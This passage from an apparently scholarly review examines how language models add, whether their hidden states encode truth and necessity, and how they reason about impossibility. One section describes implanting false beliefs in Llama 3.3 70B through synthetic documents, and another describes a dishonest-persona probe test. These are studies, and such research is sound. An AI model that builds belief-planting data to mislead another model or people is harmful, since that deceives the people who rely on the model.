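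Errors offer a third test. If a mechanism works with numbers, its mistakes should depend on the arithmetic and not on how common the numbers are in text. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied Qwen3-4B on 10,000 problems that each added three ten-digit numbers. The model writes its answer from left to right, so it must allow for a carry before it has written the digits that produce it. Wen and colleagues propose that it estimates a continuous quantity and then rounds down. For the hundreds column of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so the quantity is

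14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

and the carry is 1. They suppose that the model's estimate contains random noise. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, an estimate of 1.51 would almost never cross a whole number. But if the true value were 1.98, the estimate would reach 2 about 42 per cent of the time, and the digit would come out one too high. The model's errors did cluster near these boundaries, as did the close-carry mistakes that Bie and colleagues found in larger models.

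A heuristic mechanism can pass this test too, since a noisy estimate of size also fails near boundaries. The test still counts against explanations based on text frequency, because nothing about ordinary text makes a value of 1.98 rarer than one of 1.51.

Tests on long random numbers do not show that frequency has no effect, because those numbers are all about equally unfamiliar. GPT-J is the model in which Kantamneni and Tegmark traced addition by rotation in most detail, yet Razeghi and colleagues found that it added common numbers more accurately than rare ones. A model can evidently have a mechanism that covers every two-digit sum and still be more accurate on some numbers than others. Researchers could isolate the effect of frequency by comparing common and rare numbers whose sums are equally close to a carry boundary.

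### Whether the mechanism amounts to understanding

Beckmann and Queloz hold that understanding a subject means grasping the connections that unify it, so they count the compact circuit for modular addition as principled understanding. They argue that large language models contain related circuits, and so have at least some of the internal organisation needed to understand a principle.

Beckmann and Queloz also accept that such circuits do not work alone. Language models run many mechanisms at once, including recall of training text, shallow shortcuts and general procedures, and Beckmann and Queloz compare the output to the verdict of a very large committee. In studies of syllogisms, a circuit that tracked logical form was sometimes overridden by circuits that responded to how plausible the statements were. Beckmann and Queloz point out that people rely on shortcuts too, but people can override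 them and look for a smaller set of principles. The two researchers see little sign of this in language models.

This concession supports a strong reply to their argument. If a procedure counts as understanding because it is compact, evidence from a small network does not apply to a language model that relies on thousands of partial rules. In Pythia-6.9B, for example, no compact algorithm ever replaced the heuristics.

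A result from the interpretability company Goodfire strengthens the reply. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, measured how sharply a model's average loss rises when its weights change in different directions. Directions that matter for many inputs have a large effect on the average, while those that matter for only a few have a small one. The researchers removed directions of the second kind from three layers of OLMo-2 7B. The table gives performance afterwards as a percentage of what it was before:

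| Task | Performance retained |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Finding facts in a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The edit impaired arithmetic at least as much as the recall of facts, but hardly affected logical reasoning. In a word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as before but gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. A critic of Beckmann and Queloz could say that arithmetic in this model is more like recalling capital cities than reasoning.

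But weights can have a narrow use without storing individual answers. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model had memorised sums or needed specialised weights for precise calculation. They measured the curvature of the loss on a broad sample of training text, most of which presumably involved no addition, so weights used only for addition would have had little effect on the average loss, even if they added perfectly. The 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B are narrow in this way, yet they serve four tasks.

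Repeating the measurement on text that contains only sums could help decide between these explanations. Weights that implement a general method should then matter for nearly every example, while weights that store single answers should still matter for only a few. Merullo and colleagues also found that the edit mostly preserved accuracy on the most common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but reduced accuracy on the rarest, such as a company's chief executive, by 78 per cent. Comparing common and rare sums in the same way would show whether the weights used for arithmetic depend on frequency as those used for facts do.

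## Whether hidden states separate true sums from likely ones

A model can calculate 36 + 59 without representing internally whether the statement "36 + 59 = 95" is true. Researchers look for such a truth representation by training probes to tell true statements from false ones using the model's hidden states. Most of the evidence concerns simple facts, such as which country a city is in, but some covers sums and comparisons of numbers.

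### Finding a truth direction

Researchers can treat a hidden state as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If true statements tend to lie to one side of false ones, the direction from the false to the true is called a truth direction. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found it by averaging the hidden states of true statements, averaging those of false ones and subtracting:

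θ = average for true statements − average for false statements

To classify a new statement with hidden state h, the probe projects it onto this direction:

score = θ · (h − m)

Here m is the average over the training statements, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A positive score means "true".

Suppose hidden states have only two entries, and their averages are (3, 1) for true sums and (1, 2) for false ones. Then θ is (2, −1) and m is (2, 1.5). A new sum with hidden state (2.5, 0.5) scores 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−1) = 2, so the probe labels it true. One with hidden state (1, 1) scores −1.5, so the probe labels it false.

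### Statements that are true but unlikely

True statements are usually more probable as text than false ones, so a direction found this way might track only probability. Marks and Tegmark checked this with negated statements. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B rated France the most probable country to follow "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the statement false. The correlation between truth and the model's log probability was 0.85 for ordinary statements about cities but −0.63 for negated ones. For translations of Spanish words, it was 0.95 for ordinary statements and −0.89 for negated ones. A probe that tracked only probability would therefore tend to get negated statements wrong.

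The researchers also deliberately trained such a probe, using text that stated no facts and ended in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely. It did well on ordinary translations but worse than chance on statements where the true ones tended to be less likely. Probes trained on true and false statements did better, which is good evidence that the larger LLaMA-2 models represent more about simple facts than how plausible they sound.

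In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, such as "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four," correctly classified more than 95 per cent of statements about what Spanish words mean. The number comparisons are necessarily true or necessarily false, whereas a Spanish word could have had a different meaning. But on these ordinary translations, a probe that tracked how probable a statement was would do almost as well as one that tracked whether it was true, so this result alone does not show that the shared direction represented truth.

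Training on both kinds of comparison mattered. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated in one direction for "larger than" and in the opposite direction for "smaller than". A feature that recorded only whether the first number was bigger would produce this pattern. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both kinds separated in the same direction.

### When the truth has to be calculated

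In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) compared facts that a model can recall with equations that it has to work out. They studied four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Each of three sets contained 1,000 equations, with one, two or three operations:

- 37 + 15 = 52
- (37 + 15) − 4 = 48
- (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13

Half the equations in each set were false, with answers off by 1 to 10. The researchers trained a probe at every layer and measured each probe's AUROC, the chance that it gives a random true statement a higher score than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

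In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, probes separated true from false statements about cities almost perfectly from the early or middle layers on. For one-operation equations, the AUROC was only about 0.65 at layer 12, and clear separation came much later. This fits Yan's finding that a closely related model has computed a sum by about layer 19. Probes did much worse on longer equations. At layer 25, a probe trained on two-operation equations scored below 0.65 on three-operation ones. When the prompt asked whether each equation was correct, even a probe trained on three-operation equations scored only 0.59 on other three-operation equations.

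Facts that require counting caused similar trouble, so the difficulty is not specific to numerals and operators. One set contained statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these statements reached 0.82 on them, while one trained on lists of two cities reached only 0.57. Performance dropped as soon as the lists had three cities, when checking that every city is in the country is no longer enough.

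Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly for recalled facts and fail when a model has to compute and store intermediate results, but they did not examine the models' own answers. A model that has not computed (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) by the end of the equation has nothing to compare with 13, so it cannot mark the equation as true. The failure may therefore come from the calculation rather than from how the model represents truth. Testing only equations that the model can solve without writing out steps would help distinguish these explanations.

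Probing the wrong layer can also give misleading results. Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained on ordinary city statements ranked the negated versions almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0. They had probably picked up something like the association between Paris and France. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both ordinary and negated statements.

Adding instructions, with "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, also made the truth directions for simple facts almost perpendicular to those found without instructions. Probes trained on arithmetic transferred better to facts. The probe for one-operation equations averaged an AUROC of 0.96 on three kinds of city statement without instructions and 1.0 with them. The probe for two-operation equations transferred weakly without instructions but reached 0.96 with them. Putting random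 words before the statement did not have this effect. The improvement was clear in the Llama models but less so for arithmetic in the Gemma models.

One of the three kinds of city statement was negated. To average 0.96, the probe must have scored at least about 0.87 on the negated statements, even if it was perfect on the other two kinds. A probe that recognised only probable equations should have done badly on them, because they come from the set in which Marks and Tegmark found that truth and probability diverge. This is the best evidence in these studies that a truth representation covers simple sums, but it is indirect, because "37 + 15 = 52" is presumably also more probable than "37 + 15 = 49". A more direct test would use statements such as "37 + 15 is not 52", which is false but contains the expected number.

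### Reading numbers and mistakes

Before a model can check a sum, it has to represent the numbers in it. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) examined embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens before the first layer, in models with a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999. In most of these models, a probe based on waves almost perfectly recovered the values of numbers it had not been trained on. It recovered none from random lists or shuffled embeddings, so the probe was not supplying the values itself.

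OLMo 2 32B was the exception. The probe performed poorly on its embeddings, yet the model got only 0.05 per cent of additions wrong. A probe may therefore fail simply because the researchers looked for the wrong pattern.

In the smallest Llama 3 model, the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. When Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted the embeddings of those four numbers to fit the pattern, the error rate on additions involving them fell from 17.6 to 13.0 per cent. This suggests that the model uses the pattern to add, although the experiment was small. In a follow-up, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025), Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues decoded numbers from hidden states as models read ordinary sentences, with over 90 per cent accuracy in most cases. Probes trained on such sentences also worked on arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on arithmetic prompts did not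 work well on sentences.

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained two probes on the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B as it worked on three-digit additions such as 327 + 471. One predicted the first digit of the model's answer, and the other predicted the first digit of the true sum. Both were right more than 90 per cent of the time in the last few layers. The model got half of the problems wrong, so a probe that could read only the model's answer would have found the true digit about half the time.

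The second probe might have been reading the two numbers and adding them itself. The researchers checked and found that probes could already read the digits of both numbers at layer 5, but no probe could read the sum accurately until much later. A probe that did its own addition should have succeeded earlier. Sun and colleagues cautiously conclude that the later layers contain partial, noisy information about the right answer, which the probe refines.

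Comparing the two predictions gave an error detector that was more than 90 per cent accurate. Without further training, it was about 85 per cent accurate on steps in word problems. But when the researchers used such a detector to flag mistakes and prompted the model to redo those steps, the model corrected at most 11.8 per cent of them.

Finding the correct sum in a model's hidden states also doesn't show that they represent whether an equation is true. A model might compute 798 but not compare it with the number in "327 + 471 = 797". *The Validation Gap* (2025) argues that language models compute arithmetic results but fail to validate them.

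### A right count and a wrong answer

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) described a sharper conflict between hidden states and answers. The models had to count how often "apple" appeared in a list that repeated it ten times. Llama-3.2-1B always answered 8 and Llama-3.2-3B always answered 14. Yet a linear probe could recover the count almost perfectly from nearly every layer, including those where the wrong answer emerged.

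Venkatesh traced the wrong answers to blocks of neurons 85 to 93 per cent of the way through the models. The table shows the top-ranked number before and after such a block, found by applying the model's final output step early to the hidden state. The last column gives the model's answer when Venkatesh set the block's output to zero.

| Model | Words in list | Before the block | After the block | Answer without the block |
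|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 12 | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11 | 10 | 14 | 10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12 | 10 | 14 | 14 |

Venkatesh describes the block as overwriting a correctly encoded count with a fixed wrong answer. The interventions show that the blocks affect the answer, but the table does not fit the rest of that description well. Before the block, the smaller model favoured 12 whether the list had 10, 12 or 15 words, and the larger one favoured 10 for three different lengths. Removing the block never restored the right answer in these cases. When Venkatesh instead replaced the larger model's block with its average output on lists of different words, the answers were 11, 11 and 13, and only the answer for the 11-word list was right.

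The probe recovered the correct count, but it may have relied on the length of the prompt rather than a count of apples, since each extra word also made the prompt one token longer. Researchers could rule this out by keeping the list at 15 words and changing only how many of them were "apple".

Other studies have recovered correct counts from models that gave wrong answers. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven models how many items were in lists of 3 to 15. When a model was wrong, a probe recovered the true count in 85 to 96 per cent of cases, compared with about 7 per cent for a probe trained on shuffled labels. The probe did not work beyond the list lengths in its training data, so it had not found a general representation of number.

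*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) found that the models' hidden states contained the count, but the models did not use it well. The directions that carried the count were almost perpendicular to those the models use to choose an output. Changing only the nine rows of the output matrix that correspond to digits raised accuracy from at most 50 per cent to between 60.7 and 100 per cent, depending on the task.

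When a model gives a wrong sum, its hidden states may not contain the right one. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested large models, including DeepSeek V3, on adding two numbers that they first had to recall. When a model failed, both numbers were still readable from its hidden states, but the sum was almost absent. The sum was among the top two candidates 10 to 16 times as often when the model succeeded as when it failed. The method looks for numbers in the form that the model uses for output, so it could miss a sum stored in another direction.

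Frequency may influence which answer a model gives even when the model encodes the right one. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) studied facts that models got wrong even though a probe could decode the correct answer. Part of the score gap between the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer came from a baseline linked to how common the tokens are. Removing the direction associated with frequency changed some answers but rarely restored the correct one, so frequency was not the main cause of the errors.

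### What else a truth probe might detect

A probe can succeed by learning the task itself. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested for this by replacing Llama-3.1-8B's weights with random ones. Probes for true statements about animals then scored between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 on the trained model. The information must therefore have come from the trained model, though this control does not show what it was.

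Hidden states that differ between true and false sums may encode how plausible a sum is rather than whether it is true. Testing with negated statements helps to rule this out, and so would testing with pairs of true and false sums to which the model assigns the same probability.

A probe may also detect consensus rather than truth. Marks and Tegmark accept that they cannot distinguish the two, because their statements were all uncontroversial. Arithmetic offers a better test than geography. Nobody has ever written down most sums of two ten-digit numbers, so a probe that separated true ones from false ones could not be detecting a recorded consensus. Researchers could also use common mistakes, such as the belief that a price returns to its starting point after rising by 50 per cent and then falling by 50 per cent. A price of 100 would rise to 150 and then fall to 75.

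A probe may also detect agreement with the model's own answer. If a model works out 37 + 15 as 53, such a probe would mark "37 + 15 = 53" as true. Sums that the model gets wrong are therefore the important test cases. If the probe marks 52 as correct, it is using information that the model's answer did not reflect. If it marks 53 as correct, it might still be detecting what the model represents as true, even though the sum is wrong. To distinguish this from agreement with the output, researchers could prompt the model to give answers that are one too high, as Gemma did in experiments by Ye and colleagues. A probe for truth should still mark 52 as correct when the output changes to 53.

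In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on facts by telling a model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Probes trained on ordinary statements then did little better than chance. Their outputs did not consistently match either the literal truth or what the instruction called for.

Finally, the model may not use what the probe finds, so researchers also alter the hidden states to see whether its judgements change. Marks and Tegmark added or subtracted a truth direction while LLaMA-2-70B judged Spanish translations. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model accepts false statements as confidently as it normally accepts true ones, or rejects true ones as confidently as it normally rejects false ones. The direction from number comparisons scored 0.66 for making false translations seem true and 1.03 for making true ones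 seem false, so a direction found with necessary statements can change judgements about contingent ones. But the direction from merely likely and unlikely text scored 0.68 and 0.27 on the same tests, so a change in judgement is not enough to prove that a direction represents truth.

### One feature for sums and facts

Ying and colleagues tested the widest range of statements, including definitions, logical truths, empirical facts and facts about fiction. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. A single direction trained on every kind of statement classified at least 85 per cent of each kind correctly, and was least accurate on logical truths. The logical truths included both comparisons such as 99 < 100 and rules of inference, so this result does not show how accurate the direction was on arithmetic alone.

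After removing the shared directions, the researchers still found others that worked for only one kind of statement. In a smaller Llama model, most of these narrower directions slightly strengthened the model's preference for correct answers to factual questions, whereas the general direction slightly weakened it. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of narrower ones, and that only the narrower ones influence the output.

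In several models, one direction separates true statements from false ones, both for simple sums and for empirical claims. No result here shows that the model itself uses this direction as a single feature for both.

Even if a single direction marked truth for both arithmetic and facts that could have been otherwise, it would not represent necessity, because it would mark both in the same way. A probe trained to label both as true learns to ignore any difference between them. A direction that worked only for arithmetic might reflect the subject matter instead of necessity. Ying and colleagues found directions that work only for fiction, where truths are not necessary, since Peter Pan could have been written as a boy who cannot fly.

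## Whether models tell the false from the impossible

"Lyon is the capital of France" and "7 + 5 = 13" are both false, so a truth direction would put them on the same side. A model that also represents necessity would separate them, because only the first could have been true. Researchers have tested a similar distinction by giving people and models descriptions of events that are unlikely, physically impossible or nonsensical. Others have tested how models reason with "must" and "might", and how much later training changes what they have learned when it contradicts it.

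### Impossible and inconceivable events

The experiments in *Shades of Zero* used 70 everyday actions, each with four endings. For example, someone might bake a cake inside an oven (probable), an air fryer (improbable), a freezer (impossible) or a sigh (inconceivable). Here, an impossible event breaks a law of nature, and an inconceivable one has an abstract thing where the action needs a physical one.

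In the first experiment, 149 people sorted the descriptions into the four categories, with "nonsense" as the label for inconceivable events. Their answers matched the researchers' categories 96 per cent of the time for probable events, 55 per cent for improbable, 63 per cent for impossible and 83 per cent for inconceivable events. Most mismatches were between neighbouring categories.

Another 50 people rated how likely each event was on a scale from 0 to 100. The average ratings, from probable to inconceivable, were 92.2, 45.6, 5.0 and 4.2, and the last two did not differ significantly. So people do not seem to use likelihood to tell impossible events from inconceivable ones, unless they make finer distinctions near zero than the scale could record.

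The third experiment measured how unexpected each ending was to a language model. This measure, called surprisal, is the negative log probability that models are trained to lower, averaged here over the tokens in the ending.

In five models, from the smallest GPT-2 to Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, average surprisal was lowest for probable endings and rose through improbable, impossible and inconceivable ones. A program that only counted word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text did not separate the four categories. The models' success can't be explained by how common the endings were either, because the inconceivable ones, such as "yesterday", were the most common on average. The models had evidently learned something about which things go with which actions.

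A model's probabilities can still be a poor guide to what is possible. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) found conditions under which every model they tested, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, did worse than chance at ranking unlikely but possible events above impossible ones. The models gave a higher probability to a car getting a parking ticket from "the brake" than from "the explorer", although only the explorer could write one. Brakes are more closely related to cars than explorers are.

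### Looking for possibility in hidden states

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, tested whether a model's hidden states separate these categories better than its probabilities do. They took pairs of sentences from *Shades of Zero* that differed only in their endings and recorded the hidden state at each final full stop. For each of the six pairs of categories, they averaged the differences between the paired hidden states to get a vector, much as Marks and Tegmark had found truth directions. To classify a new pair of sentences with the vector from probable to impossible events, for example, they projected both hidden states onto it and labelled the sentence with the higher value impossible.

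The researchers examined 11 models with up to 13 billion parameters and tested the vectors on three other collections of sentences. These described different kinds of odd events, such as a person being born with two wings, a laptop buying a teacher and a microscope funding research. In the five models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors matched or beat sentence probability on every distinction in those collections. In smaller models the results were mixed, and probability was better at separating probable events from inconceivable ones.

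The vectors were particularly useful when related words made a sentence's probability misleading. Models tended to assign a higher probability to research being funded by a microscope than by a traveller, but the vectors separated the two correctly. Some directions that the researchers had found in ordinary text, without using these categories, also did well on such sentences, so the vectors' success may not depend on anything specific to possibility.

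Lepori and colleagues also used the vectors to predict what share of people would call an event possible. The table gives some of their examples for Gemma-2-9B, in per cent:

| Event | Predicted from vectors | Predicted from sentence probability | People who said "possible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean a car | 99 | 70 | 100 |
| Clean a road | 94 | 62 | 97 |
| Clean a cloud | 9 | 57 | 5 |
| Stay awake for 5 hours | 94 | 59 | 100 |
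| Stay awake for 5 days | 67 | 63 | 53 |
| Stay awake for 5 years | 25 | 60 | 5 |

Sentence probability barely separated cleaning a cloud from cleaning a road, although almost everyone thought that only the road was possible.

Some evidence suggests that the vectors can influence what a model writes. Adding the direction for impossible events to Gemma-2-2B's hidden states changed its completions of "Someone fed the child with a" from "spoon" to phrases such as "new song" and "snake". However, the effect was unreliable. With the direction for inconceivable events added, Llama-3.2-3B still wrote about someone hitting a ball with a bat.

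The distinctions appeared in much the same order as models got larger, as training went on, and from earlier layers to later ones. Models first separated inconceivable events from the rest, then probable events from impossible ones, then probable events from improbable ones, and finally improbable events from impossible ones.

Children also find it hard to tell improbable events from impossible ones. *Shades of Zero* reviews research showing that preschool children can distinguish impossible events, such as walking on water, from ordinary ones. But they often say that improbable events, such as growing a beard down to one's toes, are impossible too. They improve with age. One explanation is that young children try to imagine the event, fail, and conclude that it cannot happen. Mill accused Whewell of a similar inference.

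These studies of children are about events, so they do not show when children begin to think that a sum could not have been different. A researcher could ask children whether 2 + 2 might be 5 in a country where all the teachers agreed that it was. A child might say yes because they think of sums as school rules, or only because they think people there would use the word "five" differently. To distinguish the two, the researcher would also need to ask about piles of real objects.

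### Where a false sum fits

A false sum such as 7 + 5 = 13 fits neither of the two extreme categories, and it breaks no law of nature. By Lepori and colleagues' definition, an impossible event might happen in a world with different laws. "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer" is therefore a contingent falsehood, like "Lyon is the capital of France", and a vector that separates impossible events from improbable ones separates two kinds of contingent statement.

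Inconceivable events, such as baking a cake inside a sigh, are closer to false sums because they happen in no possible world. Philosophers disagree about whether sentences describing them are false or have no literal meaning. If the sentences are false, they are necessarily false, and the vector between impossible and inconceivable events would separate contingent falsehoods from necessary ones.

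But a model can recognise these sentences without any grasp of necessity, just by detecting a word of the wrong kind. *Shades of Zero* compares this to a program that calculates square roots. Given 45, the program calculates an answer, but given the word "dog", it reports an error without calculating anything. A false arithmetic statement such as "The square root of 45 is 7" would pass this check because it has a number everywhere it needs one. Showing that it is false requires calculation.

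The evidence about the vector between impossible and inconceivable events fits this simpler explanation. Its values correlated mainly with how easy people found a sentence to picture and how much it made them think of physical objects and places. The inconceivable endings were abstract words, such as "applause" and "yesterday", so the vector may have detected abstractness. None of the three other collections contained both impossible and inconceivable events, so Lepori and colleagues tested this vector only on sentences like the ones they made it from.

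Events that are impossible for arithmetical reasons would make a better test. Consider arranging whole tiles in equal rows:

| | Two equal rows | Three equal rows |
|---|---|---|
| 14 tiles | Possible | Impossible |
| 15 tiles | Impossible | Possible |

Each number of tiles and each number of rows appears once in a possible event and once in an impossible one, so neither number alone determines whether an arrangement is possible. All four sentences describe ordinary physical objects and require only a small division. If a vector made from physically impossible events also identified the two impossible arrangements, it would represent something broader than the laws of nature. But it might still treat both kinds of impossibility alike, and a representation of necessity would also have to distinguish arranging 15 tiles in two equal rows from baking a cake in a freezer.

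### Reasoning with "must" and "might"

Researchers can also study how models treat necessity by giving them arguments that contain words for it, such as "must". In *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024) tested 29 models, all now out of date, on short arguments of this kind. Almost all the models accepted two fallacies. One was to infer from "the keys might be upstairs and they might be downstairs" that the keys might be in both places at once. The other was to infer from "the keys must be upstairs or downstairs" that either they must be upstairs or they must be downstairs.

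Many models also gave inconsistent answers. They concluded that Fido is inside from two premises: he is either inside or must be in the garden, and it is not the case that he must be in the garden. They rejected the same conclusion when the second premise was that Fido might not be in the garden. Yet they also accepted that "might not" implies "not must", so anyone who accepts the first argument has to accept the second.

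In these arguments, "must" marks a conclusion drawn from evidence, as in "Fred must have stolen the book". A model could reason perfectly with this kind of "must" without being able to tell which truths could have been otherwise.

Wang and Shi (2025), in *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance*, set out to test necessity and possibility directly, although they expressed necessity with phrases such as "it is certain that". One of their argument forms is roughly: "It is certain that Jane is watching a show, or it is certain that John is reading a book. It is not certain that Jane is watching a show. So it is certain that John is reading a book."

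All the models did better on arguments about possibility than on arguments about necessity. OpenAI's o1, for example, got 100 per cent of the possibility arguments right and 77.3 per cent of the necessity arguments. The gap was smaller for people, who got 64.0 per cent and 56.6 per cent right.

The argument about Jane and John would be just as valid with "it is possible that" or even "the neighbours say that" in place of "it is certain that", so a system that followed only the form of the argument would do equally well on every version. Wang and Shi found that the models leaned towards answering yes to questions about possibility and no to questions about necessity, a bias that had nothing to do with the logic.

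A more demanding test changes what "necessary" means from one problem to the next. In the standard account of modal logic, which Kripke helped to develop, a statement is necessary at a world if it is true at every world accessible from it, meaning every world that counts as possible relative to it. Different rules about accessibility produce different logics, and an argument can be valid in one logic and invalid in another.

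Andrieu and Sileo (2026), in *Same Formulas, Different Semantics*, gave models the same argument under two rules that led to different right answers. In one problem, the premise is that a signal is active and an alarm is sounding in the current world. The conclusion is that every accessible world can reach a world where both are true. If accessibility always works in both directions, the conclusion follows, because every accessible world can reach the current one. If the rule says only that every world can reach itself and that any world reachable in two steps is reachable in one, the conclusion does not follow, because there may be no way back.

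A model scored a point only if it got both versions right. Random answers would score 25 per cent on average. The researchers balanced the 160 pairs so that looking only at the rule, without reading the argument, could score at most 50 per cent. When models had to answer immediately, the results were:

| Model | Pairs with both answers right |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.4% |
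| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.0% |

The two DeepSeek models scored far below chance because they often gave the same answer under both rules, which guarantees a mistake. With reasoning switched on, DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from 4.4 to 88.1 per cent on the same prompts. Its low score therefore reflected how it was answering, not an inability to follow the rules. The remaining mistakes can come from using a property of accessibility that the problem does not mention.

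Following a modal logic doesn't require knowing which truths are necessary. The logic determines only what follows if a statement is necessary. If a problem used "7 + 5 = 12" in place of the statement about the signal, the logic would allow worlds where it is false, because it treats each basic statement as a label. A model could therefore get all 160 pairs right without representing sums as necessary. Conversely, a bookkeeper with no opinion about accessibility between worlds may know that a column of figures could not have had a different total.

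### Implanting false beliefs

Training a model to accept a falsehood can show how strongly it holds the corresponding truth. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. For each claim, another model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true. The researchers trained Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

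The claims fell into four groups, according to how plausible they were to begin with. Some were about events after the model's original training data ended, and others were false but believable accounts of earlier events. "Subtle" claims were technical falsehoods, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. "Egregious" claims, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, contradicted basic knowledge.

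The training worked well for most of the claims. Models used the claims in related tasks and defended them in debates with another model. They usually stood by the claims even after the researchers told them that they had just been trained on something false and should rely on common sense. The training worked less well for egregious claims. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

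One of the nine egregious claims was that mathematical relationships vary with place, time and conditions, so that 2 + 2 gives different results in different places and π fluctuates between 3.14 and 3.17. This directly contradicts the view that arithmetic truths are necessary. A model could accept the claim and still answer 4 when asked for 2 + 2 with no place named. To test whether it had accepted the claim, researchers would have to ask whether the sum is the same everywhere.

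Slocum and colleagues mostly report averages for whole categories, which do not show whether this claim was harder to implant than the others. Its category, egregious claims, also included the claims that New Zealand has a third main island and that cakes should bake at 450°F. Both are false, but New Zealand could have had a third main island. The weaker results for egregious claims therefore reflect how implausible the claims were, not whether they could have been true. This is closer to Quine's picture, in which beliefs differ by degree in how hard they are to give up.

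The study suggests a way to test whether a model treats arithmetic as necessary. Before the training, the researchers measured how much probability the model gave to each false claim when choosing between it and the truth. On most tests, this probability explained about 60 per cent of the variation in how well the claims took hold. If a model treated arithmetic as necessary, a false mathematical claim might take hold less well than this relationship predicts. One mathematical claim is too few to establish that, so researchers would need to compare a set of false mathematical claims with a set of false contingent ones to which the model gave similarly low probabilities before training.

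They would also need to make the documents equally good. Slocum and colleagues found that training worked better when the documents agreed with the false account and stated it clearly, while realism mattered much less. Writing consistently about a world where sums vary is much harder than writing consistently about an extra island, since a bill added up in one city and paid in another would have two totals. A model might therefore fail to learn a false mathematical claim because the documents were muddled, even if it did not treat arithmetic as special.

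### Firm beliefs and necessary truths

Even if no amount of training could remove 2 + 2 = 4 from a model, this would not show that the model represents the sum as necessary. How hard a belief is to change is a separate question from whether it could have been false. For example, a person can be completely certain that they have two hands and still describe how an accident might have left them with one.

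*Frontier Language Models Are Not Robust to Adversarial Arithmetic* (Freeman, Culp and colleagues, 2023) found that language models of 2023 could be persuaded to give wrong answers to sums as simple as 2 + 2. This shows that their answers were unstable, but it doesn't show that the models treated more than one answer as possible. A schoolchild who gives in to a confident adult may still think that a sum has only one possible answer.

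Suppositions offer a more direct test, because a necessary truth stays true however other facts vary. Some suppositions, such as a different outcome to a war, would change the capital of Peru, but none would change the sum of 7 and 5. If a researcher asked a model to suppose that gravity follows a different law and then asked for 7 + 5, an unchanged answer would prove little, because that supposition would not change Peru's capital either.

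The suppositions therefore have to seem relevant to the sum. If a model represents 7 + 5 = 12 as necessary, its answers should be that if everyone had always believed that 7 + 5 is 13, everyone would be wrong; that if people wrote "13" for the number twelve, only the notation would be different; and that if two liquids shrank when mixed, 7 litres and 5 litres would not fill a 12-litre container, but 7 + 5 would still be 12. Its answers should also allow that comparable changes could make other statements false. For example, Paris would not be the capital of France if a French government had moved the capital to Lyon.

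A model that distinguishes false claims from impossible ones should find a contradiction when it works out the consequences of 7 + 5 = 13 while keeping the other rules of arithmetic, but not when it works out the consequences of France being governed from Lyon. Willingness to pretend is not enough to show that a model makes this distinction. Slocum and colleagues told models to pretend that false claims were true, and the models mostly answered accordingly until the researchers also asked them to examine their reasoning. A model could presumably pretend that 7 + 5 is 13 in the same way.

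A model's training data may also include discussions of these examples, from which it could have learned what philosophers say about them. Researchers could make this less likely by using long random sums and unfamiliar suppositions, and by including false sums that the model accepts as true. If the model also labels its own wrong answers necessary, it would still be treating arithmetic as a subject in which whatever is true has to be true, as Kripke treated Goldbach's conjecture, so this would not count against it.

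## Proofs of general statements absent from the training text

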